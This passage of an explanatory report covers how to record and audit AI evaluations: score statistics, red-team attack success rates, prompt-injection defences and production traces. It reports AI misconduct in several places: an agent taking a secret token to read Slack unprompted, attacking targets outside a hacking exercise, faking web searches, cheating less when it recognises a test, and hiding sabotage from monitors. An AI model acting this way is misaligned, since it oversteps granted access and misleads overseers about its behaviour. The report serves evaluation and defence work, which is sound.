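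Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and gets 30 of the other 60 right. It scores 30%, but it correctly answered half the questions it attempted, which is closer to what a user could get after getting past the refusals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills, that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it will be once somebody breaks them.

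A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. Its scores were nearly perfect anyway. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without that threat. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the threat was real. Someone who had only the scores would have had no reason to doubt the result.

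The network asks evaluators to record every change they make during elicitation, including settings they later dropped, along with why they made it and what effect it had. An auditor can then see whether the evaluators tried the obvious approaches. A low score deserves much less weight if the log shows two prompts and one afternoon's work than if it shows three weeks of work by people who know the subject.

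The record should show which questions testers used for exploring, for tuning the prompts and settings, and for the final score, so an outsider can check that no final question appeared during tuning. If testers try 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and keep the best, part of the improvement is luck and will not carry over to new questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

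### How far chance could move the score

Suppose the assistant also takes a test of 500 product questions and gets 400 right. Another 500 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (3.5 points) either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

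Tests of dangerous skills are sometimes much smaller. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, on which a score of 50% would have an interval of about ±17 points. Setting aside part of a test for elicitation also widens the interval. If testers keep 100 to 150 of 500 questions (20–30%) for the final score, the standard error of an 80% score rises to between 3.3 and 4 points. The network notes that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

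The formula is inaccurate for rare events. With six leaks in 500 conversations, it gives an interval of 0.2% to 2.2%, while an exact calculation gives 0.4% to 2.6%. With no leaks, it gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the company can be certain the assistant never leaks.

It also fails when the questions are not independent. If the 500 product questions come from 100 product pages, five per page, an assistant that misreads a page will tend to get several of that page's questions wrong, so the test contains less information than 500 independent questions would. For groups, or clusters, of equal size m, the usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points and the interval widens to ±6.1. If the assistant always gets all five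 questions about a page right or all five wrong, ρ is 1 and the company has in effect asked 100 questions. To make this correction, an outsider needs the grade for each question and a label showing which page it came from.

Asking the same questions again does not remove the uncertainty about how the assistant will do on new ones. If the company asks each of the 500 questions ten times, it has 5,000 answers, and the formula gives a standard error of only 0.6 points. But suppose the assistant always gets the same 400 questions right and the same 100 wrong. Every run scores 80%, yet its score on 500 new questions could easily be 77% or 83%. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the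 wider population of similar questions. A builder who reports an interval should say which of the two it describes. The shop needs an interval for the wider population because its customers will ask new questions.

Individual grades also make comparisons more precise. Suppose a new version of the assistant scores 82% on the same 500 questions and the old version scored 80%. From the percentages alone, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the grades show that only 30 answers changed, 20 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The two-point improvement could still be luck, but the individual grades give much stronger evidence for it than the percentages alone.

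### Runs that nobody reports

All these calculations assume that the company did not choose which run to publish after seeing the results. Suppose it runs the product test five times, and the scores vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five exceeds the mean by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or about 2.3 points. The company can publish 82.3%, with an interval of ±3.5 points that looks correct, for an assistant whose average is 80%. With 20 runs, the expected gain is 3.7 points. For a test of dangerous skills, a company that wanted to look safe would publish the lowest run, and the score would be too low by the same amounts on average.

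Scores can be skewed without anyone being dishonest. An engineer who sees a disappointing score will look for a bug, probably find one, fix it and run the test again, but is less likely to look for bugs after a good score. McCaslin and colleagues report that in tests of general ability, companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or have compared their own models with competitors' outdated scores. They worry that similar things could happen with safety tests.

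Leaving out crashed conversations can also bias a score. Suppose another 20 conversations in the leak test crashed and the company excluded them. The leak rate among the 500 valid conversations is still 1.2%, but if all 20 would have ended in a leak, the true rate is 26 in 520, or 5%. That is the worst case, but crashes are rarely random. Long conversations are more likely to hit a limit, and they also give a persistent customer more chances to get the assistant to leak something. If the log keeps each conversation up to the crash, the auditor can at least check whether a leak had already occurred.

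The record should therefore include abandoned, crashed and repeated runs, each with its date, settings, purpose and the reason it ended. Most will have innocent explanations. The network tells evaluators to start with small trial runs and to label every log so that others can tell whether a run was for debugging, development or the final evaluation. It also counts preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before they start work on the model. An outsider can then compare the planned runs with the reported ones. The company could also publish the average of all five runs. This is the more honest of the two options and also the more precise, since the average has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

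### What the guidance asks for

NIST announced an initial public draft of guidance on such tests, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The network's document of July 2026 builds on that draft and still links to it, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing and running a test, and analysing and reporting the results. In November 2026, NIST published a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The draft is open for comment until February 22.

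The other three documents differ mainly in their audience. The network tells evaluators what to keep, OpenAI's playbook covers what evaluators should report, and STREAM is a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models.

| Part of the record | International Network | OpenAI | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment | Enough detail about the tasks to show what they test | Number and type of questions, and one example with a response |
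| Elicitation | Every setting tried or dropped, with reasons; separate questions for tuning | Harness, tools, methods and budget, including retries, time and cost | Model version, active safeguards and elicitation techniques |
| Grading | Full logs of model graders; checks against human judgement | Checks for cheating, refusals and faulty questions, and how they changed the score | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed |
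| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals; several trials per question | No particular statistic | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Unused runs | Labels for debugging, development and final runs | Attempts and retries, as part of the budget | Results under alternative test conditions |

The network's list is the most useful to an auditor because it is the only one that covers the raw logs in full. However, it leaves out attacks on safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. OpenAI's playbook is more helpful on agents, but outsiders also test OpenAI's own models, and the company makes its list of details subject to "security or confidentiality concerns". McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A company could meet every criterion and still have run a poor test, but readers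 would be more likely to notice.

### How published reports measure up

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist has 28 entries, but at most 23 apply to a single test because some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for model graders. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, and eight of those in full.

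No single test came close to 16. The o3 report did best on a test about laboratory protocols, where it at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but it met only 8 of 22 on another test. The best result was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The companies also left out different things. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

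Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without human scores, readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because they had taken the harder version of the virology test.

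None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

This small study covers reports published before STREAM existed, and its three scorers had helped write the standard. But two of them usually scored each test separately, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests, so the average report at the time was probably worse. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

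Reed and colleagues suggest that when a company has to keep its elicitation methods secret, an independent third party should check them and say publicly whether the company followed good practice.

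## What failed and successful attacks show

The invented customers in the leak test followed a script, whereas a real thief would try another story if the first one failed. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system do something its builder has forbidden. They may use jailbreaks to get past the system's safeguards, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or email that the system reads while working for someone else. Builders usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the forbidden outcome.

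To a security engineer, a "failed attack" is an attempt that the system resisted. In a test log, "failed" may instead mean that the system failed and the attack worked. An auditor should find out which meaning the builder uses, and she needs records of both kinds of attempt. One successful attack is enough to disprove "this assistant cannot leak", and it gives engineers something to fix. But she can't tell whether four successes came from 40 attempts or 40,000 unless the builder also kept records of the attempts that the system resisted.

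Dziemian (2026) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The successful attempts alone would show this, but Gray Swan also had to count the failed ones to compare how often attacks succeeded against each model.

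### The attack record

Suppose the shop assistant's builder hires two testers to attack it. Their record could look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant reveals any detail of an order before the user has confirmed the email address on it |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Customer chat only; the testers have read the system prompt but not the filter's rules |
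| Time and compute | Two people for three days; $400 of model use |
| Attempts | 300 conversations: 4 successes, 296 resisted |
| Adaptation to the defence | Testers changed their approach after each reply |
| Grade | A program compares each reply with the order database; a person reads all 300 conversations |
| Fix | From 9 October, order_lookup rejects any request without an order number |
| Retest after the fix | The 4 successful attacks, 50 times each: 0 successes. Two new testers who know about the fix, 300 new conversations: 0 successes |

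The builder should write down the forbidden outcome before the attacks start. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute unless both sides use the same definition of a jailbreak.

A third party also needs to be able to check how each attack was graded. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a harness that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which was all the scorer checked for. The paper estimates that simple scorers of this kind flag about 30% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, so when real successes are rare, almost all the reported ones are false alarms.

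A test attacker's time, tools and knowledge should match the claim being tested. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it, a single pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and built their own harness to apply it. A tester typing prompts by hand might have missed how serious the weakness was, so such a test would support only a claim about casual misuse. OpenAI adds that giving a test attacker too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is.

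### What zero successes can prove

In the shop's retest, none of the 300 new attempts succeeded. Suppose that every attempt had the same chance p of success and that no attempt affected another. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%. The assistant could still give way about once in a hundred attempts.

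*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers none of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of answering none of the 520. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones.

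An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in 100 independent attempts and 95% in 300. The second figure is 95% because the bound is defined as the success rate at which n attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. So even if all 300 attempts in a test fail, the builder cannot rule out that a thief with 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting an order.

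If a thief gets 100 attempts, keeping their overall chance of success to 1% requires a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt. To show that the rate is that low, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a single success. It may be easier to limit the thief's attempts, for example by blocking an account after ten refusals. The builder can then make a stronger claim about the whole system, provided somebody has also tested the blocking.

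### Why attacks are not random draws

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from each one. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start again without seeing the first expert's notes. If the two new testers in the shop's retest worked separately, they ran two trials. With n = 2, the formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the chance that a campaign like theirs succeeds.

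Successful attacks also cluster in certain scenarios. In one of the prompt injection tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the scenarios, but it did so in 13.

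The clustering was stronger when the model was operating a computer. Of 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. An attacker who made ten attempts at that scenario would succeed at least once about 54% of the time, compared with about 5% when calculated from the average rate.

Because of this clustering, the upper bound on the attack success rate depends on what the auditor counts as a trial. In Anthropic's browser test, with the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The bound is 0.23% per attempt if she treats the 1,290 attempts as independent. If she instead treats each scenario as one trial, the bound is 2.3%, which applies to the chance that an attack succeeds within ten attempts at a new scenario. The second bound is safer because attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common.

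Whatever unit is chosen, the bound does not cover kinds of attack that nobody tried. Willison (2026) wrote of a public challenge that its 6,000 failed attempts gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The formula gives a bound of 0.05% for 6,000 attempts, but this applies only to further attempts of the same kind.

Some attacks fail because they would not work on any system. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection. Its developers also tried to test the defence with a program that learns to attack, but in most set-ups the program never had a success to learn from. The developers left these runs out of their results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A builder who wanted the defence to look good could have reported the same runs as a perfect score.

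Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the testers first attack a model they know to be vulnerable. If they cannot break that model, their failure to break the builder's system is little evidence that it is safe. They should also find out how often they break models that are acceptably safe. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, and an auditor thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the team fails to break it, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, she should lower her estimate only to 40%.

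### Defences that pass a fixed test

Many builders test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how informative such tests are. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, the team chose the kind of attacker it thought most likely to succeed. Some attackers were programs that used the system's response to each attack to improve the next one. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people and checked by hand that attacks were not simply exploiting the grader.

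The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks let through 96% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters let through 71%. In a subset of cases, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together broke every case. Against one defence, a program without information about how the defence worked succeeded 76% of the time, and one with that information succeeded 95% of the time.

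Nasr and colleagues did not measure how hard the defences were to break, and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. A shop that mainly expects casual misuse by customers might still benefit from a filter that stops simple attacks. But a builder who reported "2% attack success" for the defence that later let through 96% of attacks would have badly misled anyone worried about a determined attacker.

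The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

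Defences that work outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply for secrets before the user saw it, and it leaked none in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.02%, but they were not independent because the program adapted them from round to round.

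*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found something similar for a defence that enforces its rules outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard one. The paper rightly limits this result to the one adaptive attack it tried. In one of the three applications tested, the standard attack never succeeded even with no defence, so a zero success rate there is no evidence that the defence works. The shop's fix is also outside the model. A thief may still persuade the assistant to ask for someone's orders by name, but the tool will now reject the request.

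A builder who calls a test "adaptive" should say what the attacker adapted to. According to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trained the attacker for the coding test against earlier Claude models, on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then ran it unchanged on the new models. The attacker was better prepared for the scenarios than a real one would be, but it had not been trained on the new models' replies.

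### Retesting a fix

When an engineer repeats an attack after fixing the weakness it exposed, a few failures don't show that the fix worked. An attack that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time even without a fix. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The shop's testers repeated each attack 50 times, which is enough for an attack that works one time in ten but not for one that works one time in a hundred.

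Also, repeating the old attacks shows only that those attacks no longer work. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on training a model on examples of known attacks, which gave almost no protection against new ones. A good retest therefore includes new attacks from people who know what the builder changed. The builder should also repeat its ordinary tests, because a fix can make the system less useful to honest users. For example, the shop's assistant can no longer help a customer who has lost her order number, even if she confirms her email address.

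Small differences between the two tests may be due to chance. When Anthropic added a safeguard to one version of Opus 5 in the computer-use test, the number of successful attacks rose from 11 to 12 out of 2,800. Anthropic attributed the increase to noise, and a builder should likewise treat a drop from 12 to 11 after a fix as noise.

### Comparing success rates

People use attack success rates to rank systems and attack methods because each rate is a single percentage. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings compare different quantities. One study reported that a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 replies to each harmful request, picked the one that looked most harmful and counted a success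 if the grader also judged it harmful. For the older method, they collected one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly harmful questions to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, asking each one 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the questions, the grader counted at least one answer as harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of 17 methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different grader. Some of the questions were not really harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

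A grader can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Suppose half of the attacks on each of systems A and B succeed, and the grader classifies 80% of the replies from each system correctly. On A, it detects 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On B, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. An auditor who knew only the grader's overall accuracy would have no reason to doubt that B was more vulnerable.

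Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm. They then gave the same replies to eight graders that such papers use. For 520 replies from a Llama 3 model, the success rate was 1.9% with one grader and 7.7% with another. Most of the extra replies that the second grader counted as successes were refusals. For an older Llama 2 model, the rates with the same two graders were 4.4% and 3.5%, so which model appeared more vulnerable depended on the grader. A human reader found little difference between the models, although this was only one person's judgement. With a grader that scores harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

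Even one company's figures for one model can be hard to compare. In the system card for Opus 5, 0.56% of attacks in the coding test succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the later card for Fable 5.1, the figures for Opus 5 on that test are 2.68% and 27 scenarios. The later tests let a safety classifier pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which had done much worse, and this may explain part of the increase. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of an attack succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two cards, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks.

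Gray Swan takes the attacks for that benchmark from its contests, and models that were targets in a contest tend to do worse because people designed attacks for them. Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. Comparing the companies' own reports is even harder. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use and for different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI published a single score for one kind of use. It found no prompt-injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

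An auditor who has every attempt and every reply can repair some of these comparisons. For example, she could score the 392-reply method on a single reply, or apply the same grader to both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such corrections are often impossible because researchers did not log their experiments in enough detail.

### What a redacted record must still show

A log detailed enough for these corrections would also be useful to attackers. Waiting to release the log until the builder has fixed a weakness reduces the danger but does not remove it, since the same attack may work on other systems. Anthropic's browser test uses attacks that people first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and they still work on newer models when the safeguards are off.

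Nasr and colleagues published their methods and some of their successful attacks anyway. They argued that secrecy would be more dangerous, because builders would go on trusting weak defences. The argument is fair for research on published defences but much weaker for a prompt that gets weapons advice from a product already in use.

The builder can usually remove the wording of the attack and the harmful reply and leave everything else. The shop's customers could read that two testers with ordinary chat access and a copy of the system prompt spent three days on 300 conversations and obtained someone else's order details four times. They could also read how the builder graded the replies, when it made a fix and the results of the retest. A thief would not learn what to type from any of these details. The builder may need to trim the description of the fix, because it points to a weakness that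 other shops' assistants may share.

Kaur's reporting template works the same way. It includes the type of harm, the kind of attack, what counts as one trial, and the exact numbers of trials and successes. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, she found only one result that gave both numbers exactly. The report on Claude 2, for instance, stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, although publishing that number would not have helped an attacker. Readers therefore cannot work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

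A redacted attempt must also stay in the count. If the shop deleted its four successful attacks as too sensitive to share, the remaining record would show 296 attempts and no successes. Each attempt should keep its identifier, date and grade even if the rest is blank. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend also publishing the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what confidential reviewers examined.

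## Production traces and how long a result stays valid

A claim about the leak rate of the shop's assistant over the next three months concerns the people who use it, and the scripted customers and hired attackers were not a sample of them. The closest evidence is therefore a record of real users' conversations. A production trace covers one real task, from the user's request to the last action the system or a member of staff took on it.

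### Reading one trace

Suppose a customer writes in November that her parcel never came. The trace could look like this:

| Entry | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest identifier | manifest-0057 | Which version of the assistant handled this? |
| Request | "Order 88213 never came. I want my money back." | What did the customer ask for? |
| Retrieved material | Refund policy, edition of 1 November | Did the assistant work from the current rules? |
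| Tool call | order_lookup(88213) returns the address, the email and a courier's note: "left with Mrs Lindqvist, no. 14" | What did the assistant look up, and what could it now leak? |
| Model output | Asks for the email address on the order; the customer's answer matches | Did it check who was asking before it revealed anything? |
| Model output, draft | "The courier left it with Mrs Lindqvist at number 14." | What would the customer have read without a filter? |
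| Filter decision | privacy-filter 2.3 blocks the draft because it names a third person | Which safeguard acted, and why? |
| Model output, sent | "The courier left it with a neighbour. A colleague will look at your refund." | What did the customer read? |
| Human intervention | A member of staff approves a refund of £30 | Who decided about the money? |

The auditor can see from the trace that the model's draft named a neighbour and that only the filter kept the name from being sent. Someone who saw only the sent reply would think the conversation was faultless. If she finds many such drafts, the low leak rate depends heavily on the filter. She also needs the manifest identifier to tell which version produced each trace, because traces from before the fix on 9 October are poor evidence about the present version.

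Agents take more steps between the request and the answer, and a user may never see most of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from a trial in which OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with the new model. The user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking permission. A final message saying that the duplicates had stopped could have been true without mentioning any of this.

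Some traces also include the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to the model's actions. But Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and conceal it, monitors that could see its actions caught significantly more of the sabotage than monitors that had only the reasoning. An auditor should therefore ask for both the reasoning and the actions.

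### What real use adds and leaves out

Testers can only try inputs that somebody thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It describes "calculator hacking", a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

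They also tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. From these replays they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the live service, which nobody could have measured without the production data.

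Production traces can show how often an assistant misbehaves, but not how often that misbehaviour leads to harm. If the assistant gives a woman's new address to a former partner who knows her email and order number, the trace records a polite exchange about a parcel but not what he does next. The auditor can match complaints and support tickets to conversations, but she will miss any harm that nobody reported or connected with the assistant.

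Rare failures may also be missing from the traces. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

The auditor also cannot learn from a month without incidents what a skilled thief would have achieved. If no skilled thief tried in November, the two testers' 300 attack conversations are still better evidence of this than a million ordinary conversations.

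### Models that recognise a test

Production evidence has become more valuable because models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the results do not show that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

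Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

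The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one unusually blunt line, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, with little effect on what they did. Both findings could be right, since peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model to change its cheating in this way.

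Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. A model might behave well because it has inferred that someone is watching, or badly because it has inferred that nothing is real, and an auditor who does not know the direction of the bias cannot correct a score for it.

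Tests of GPT-6 Astra have had the same problem. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given these rates and the three-day testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Suspicion of being tested can also make a bad result hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking challenges whose instructions did not mention internet access, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its behaviour.

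*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Production traces mostly avoid this problem. A model may occasionally mistake a customer for a tester, but what it does still affects a real customer and should count toward the leak rate.

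Replays fall between tests and production in how often models take them for tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed chats as tests, close to the figure for real ones. In replayed coding tasks, where another model simulated many of the tools' responses, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison is rough because several models had produced that traffic, but it suggests that replays of agent work are easier to recognise than replays of chats.

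### Drawing a sample

Suppose the assistant held a million conversations in November and the auditor has time to read 2,000. In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so she can estimate the leak rate without knowing where leaks tend to occur. But if the true rate is 0.05%, she would find one leak on average, and about 37% of the time she would find none.

She can do better by stratifying, which means dividing the conversations into groups by risk and sampling each group separately. Say the assistant called order_lookup in 50,000 conversations, 5% of the total, and had little to leak in the rest. She reads 1,500 from the first group and finds 15 leaks, then reads 500 from the second and finds none. The first group has a leak rate of 1%, so the estimate for the whole service is 1% of 5%, or 0.05%. Dividing 15 by 2,000 would give 0.75%, which is 15 times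 too high.

The second group still needs attention because, even with no leaks in 500 conversations, its true leak rate could be as high as 0.6%. Across 950,000 conversations, that would be 5,700 leaks, far more than in the first group. She could have a program search all of them for order numbers and addresses, then read the matches.

The auditor should choose the conversations herself. The builder gives her a list of every conversation, with its identifier, date, manifest identifier and tool calls but none of the text. Once the builder can no longer change the list, she uses random numbers to choose which traces to request. If the builder made the selection, it could leave out unfavorable conversations, and if it knew her selection in advance, it could edit them. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs among the ways to detect selective disclosure, though sampling works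 only if the list is complete. If the builder cannot produce a trace she picked, she should report it as missing and not replace it.

Builders may offer their incident file instead, which is easier to collect and contains many failures. But it includes only the conversations that somebody noticed and reported, and people rarely find out that an assistant gave their address to a stranger. At a rate of 0.05%, a million conversations would include about 500 leaks, and the file might contain 12 of them. A builder who made it easier to complain would also seem to have a worse assistant, because more failures would be reported.

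Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common between releases. One used a standard OpenAI test set of real prompts that had previously led its models to misbehave. The other replayed a uniform sample of conversations. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test set predicted the direction correctly in seven, about the same as chance, and the replays did so in 12.

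### Privacy, deletion and redaction

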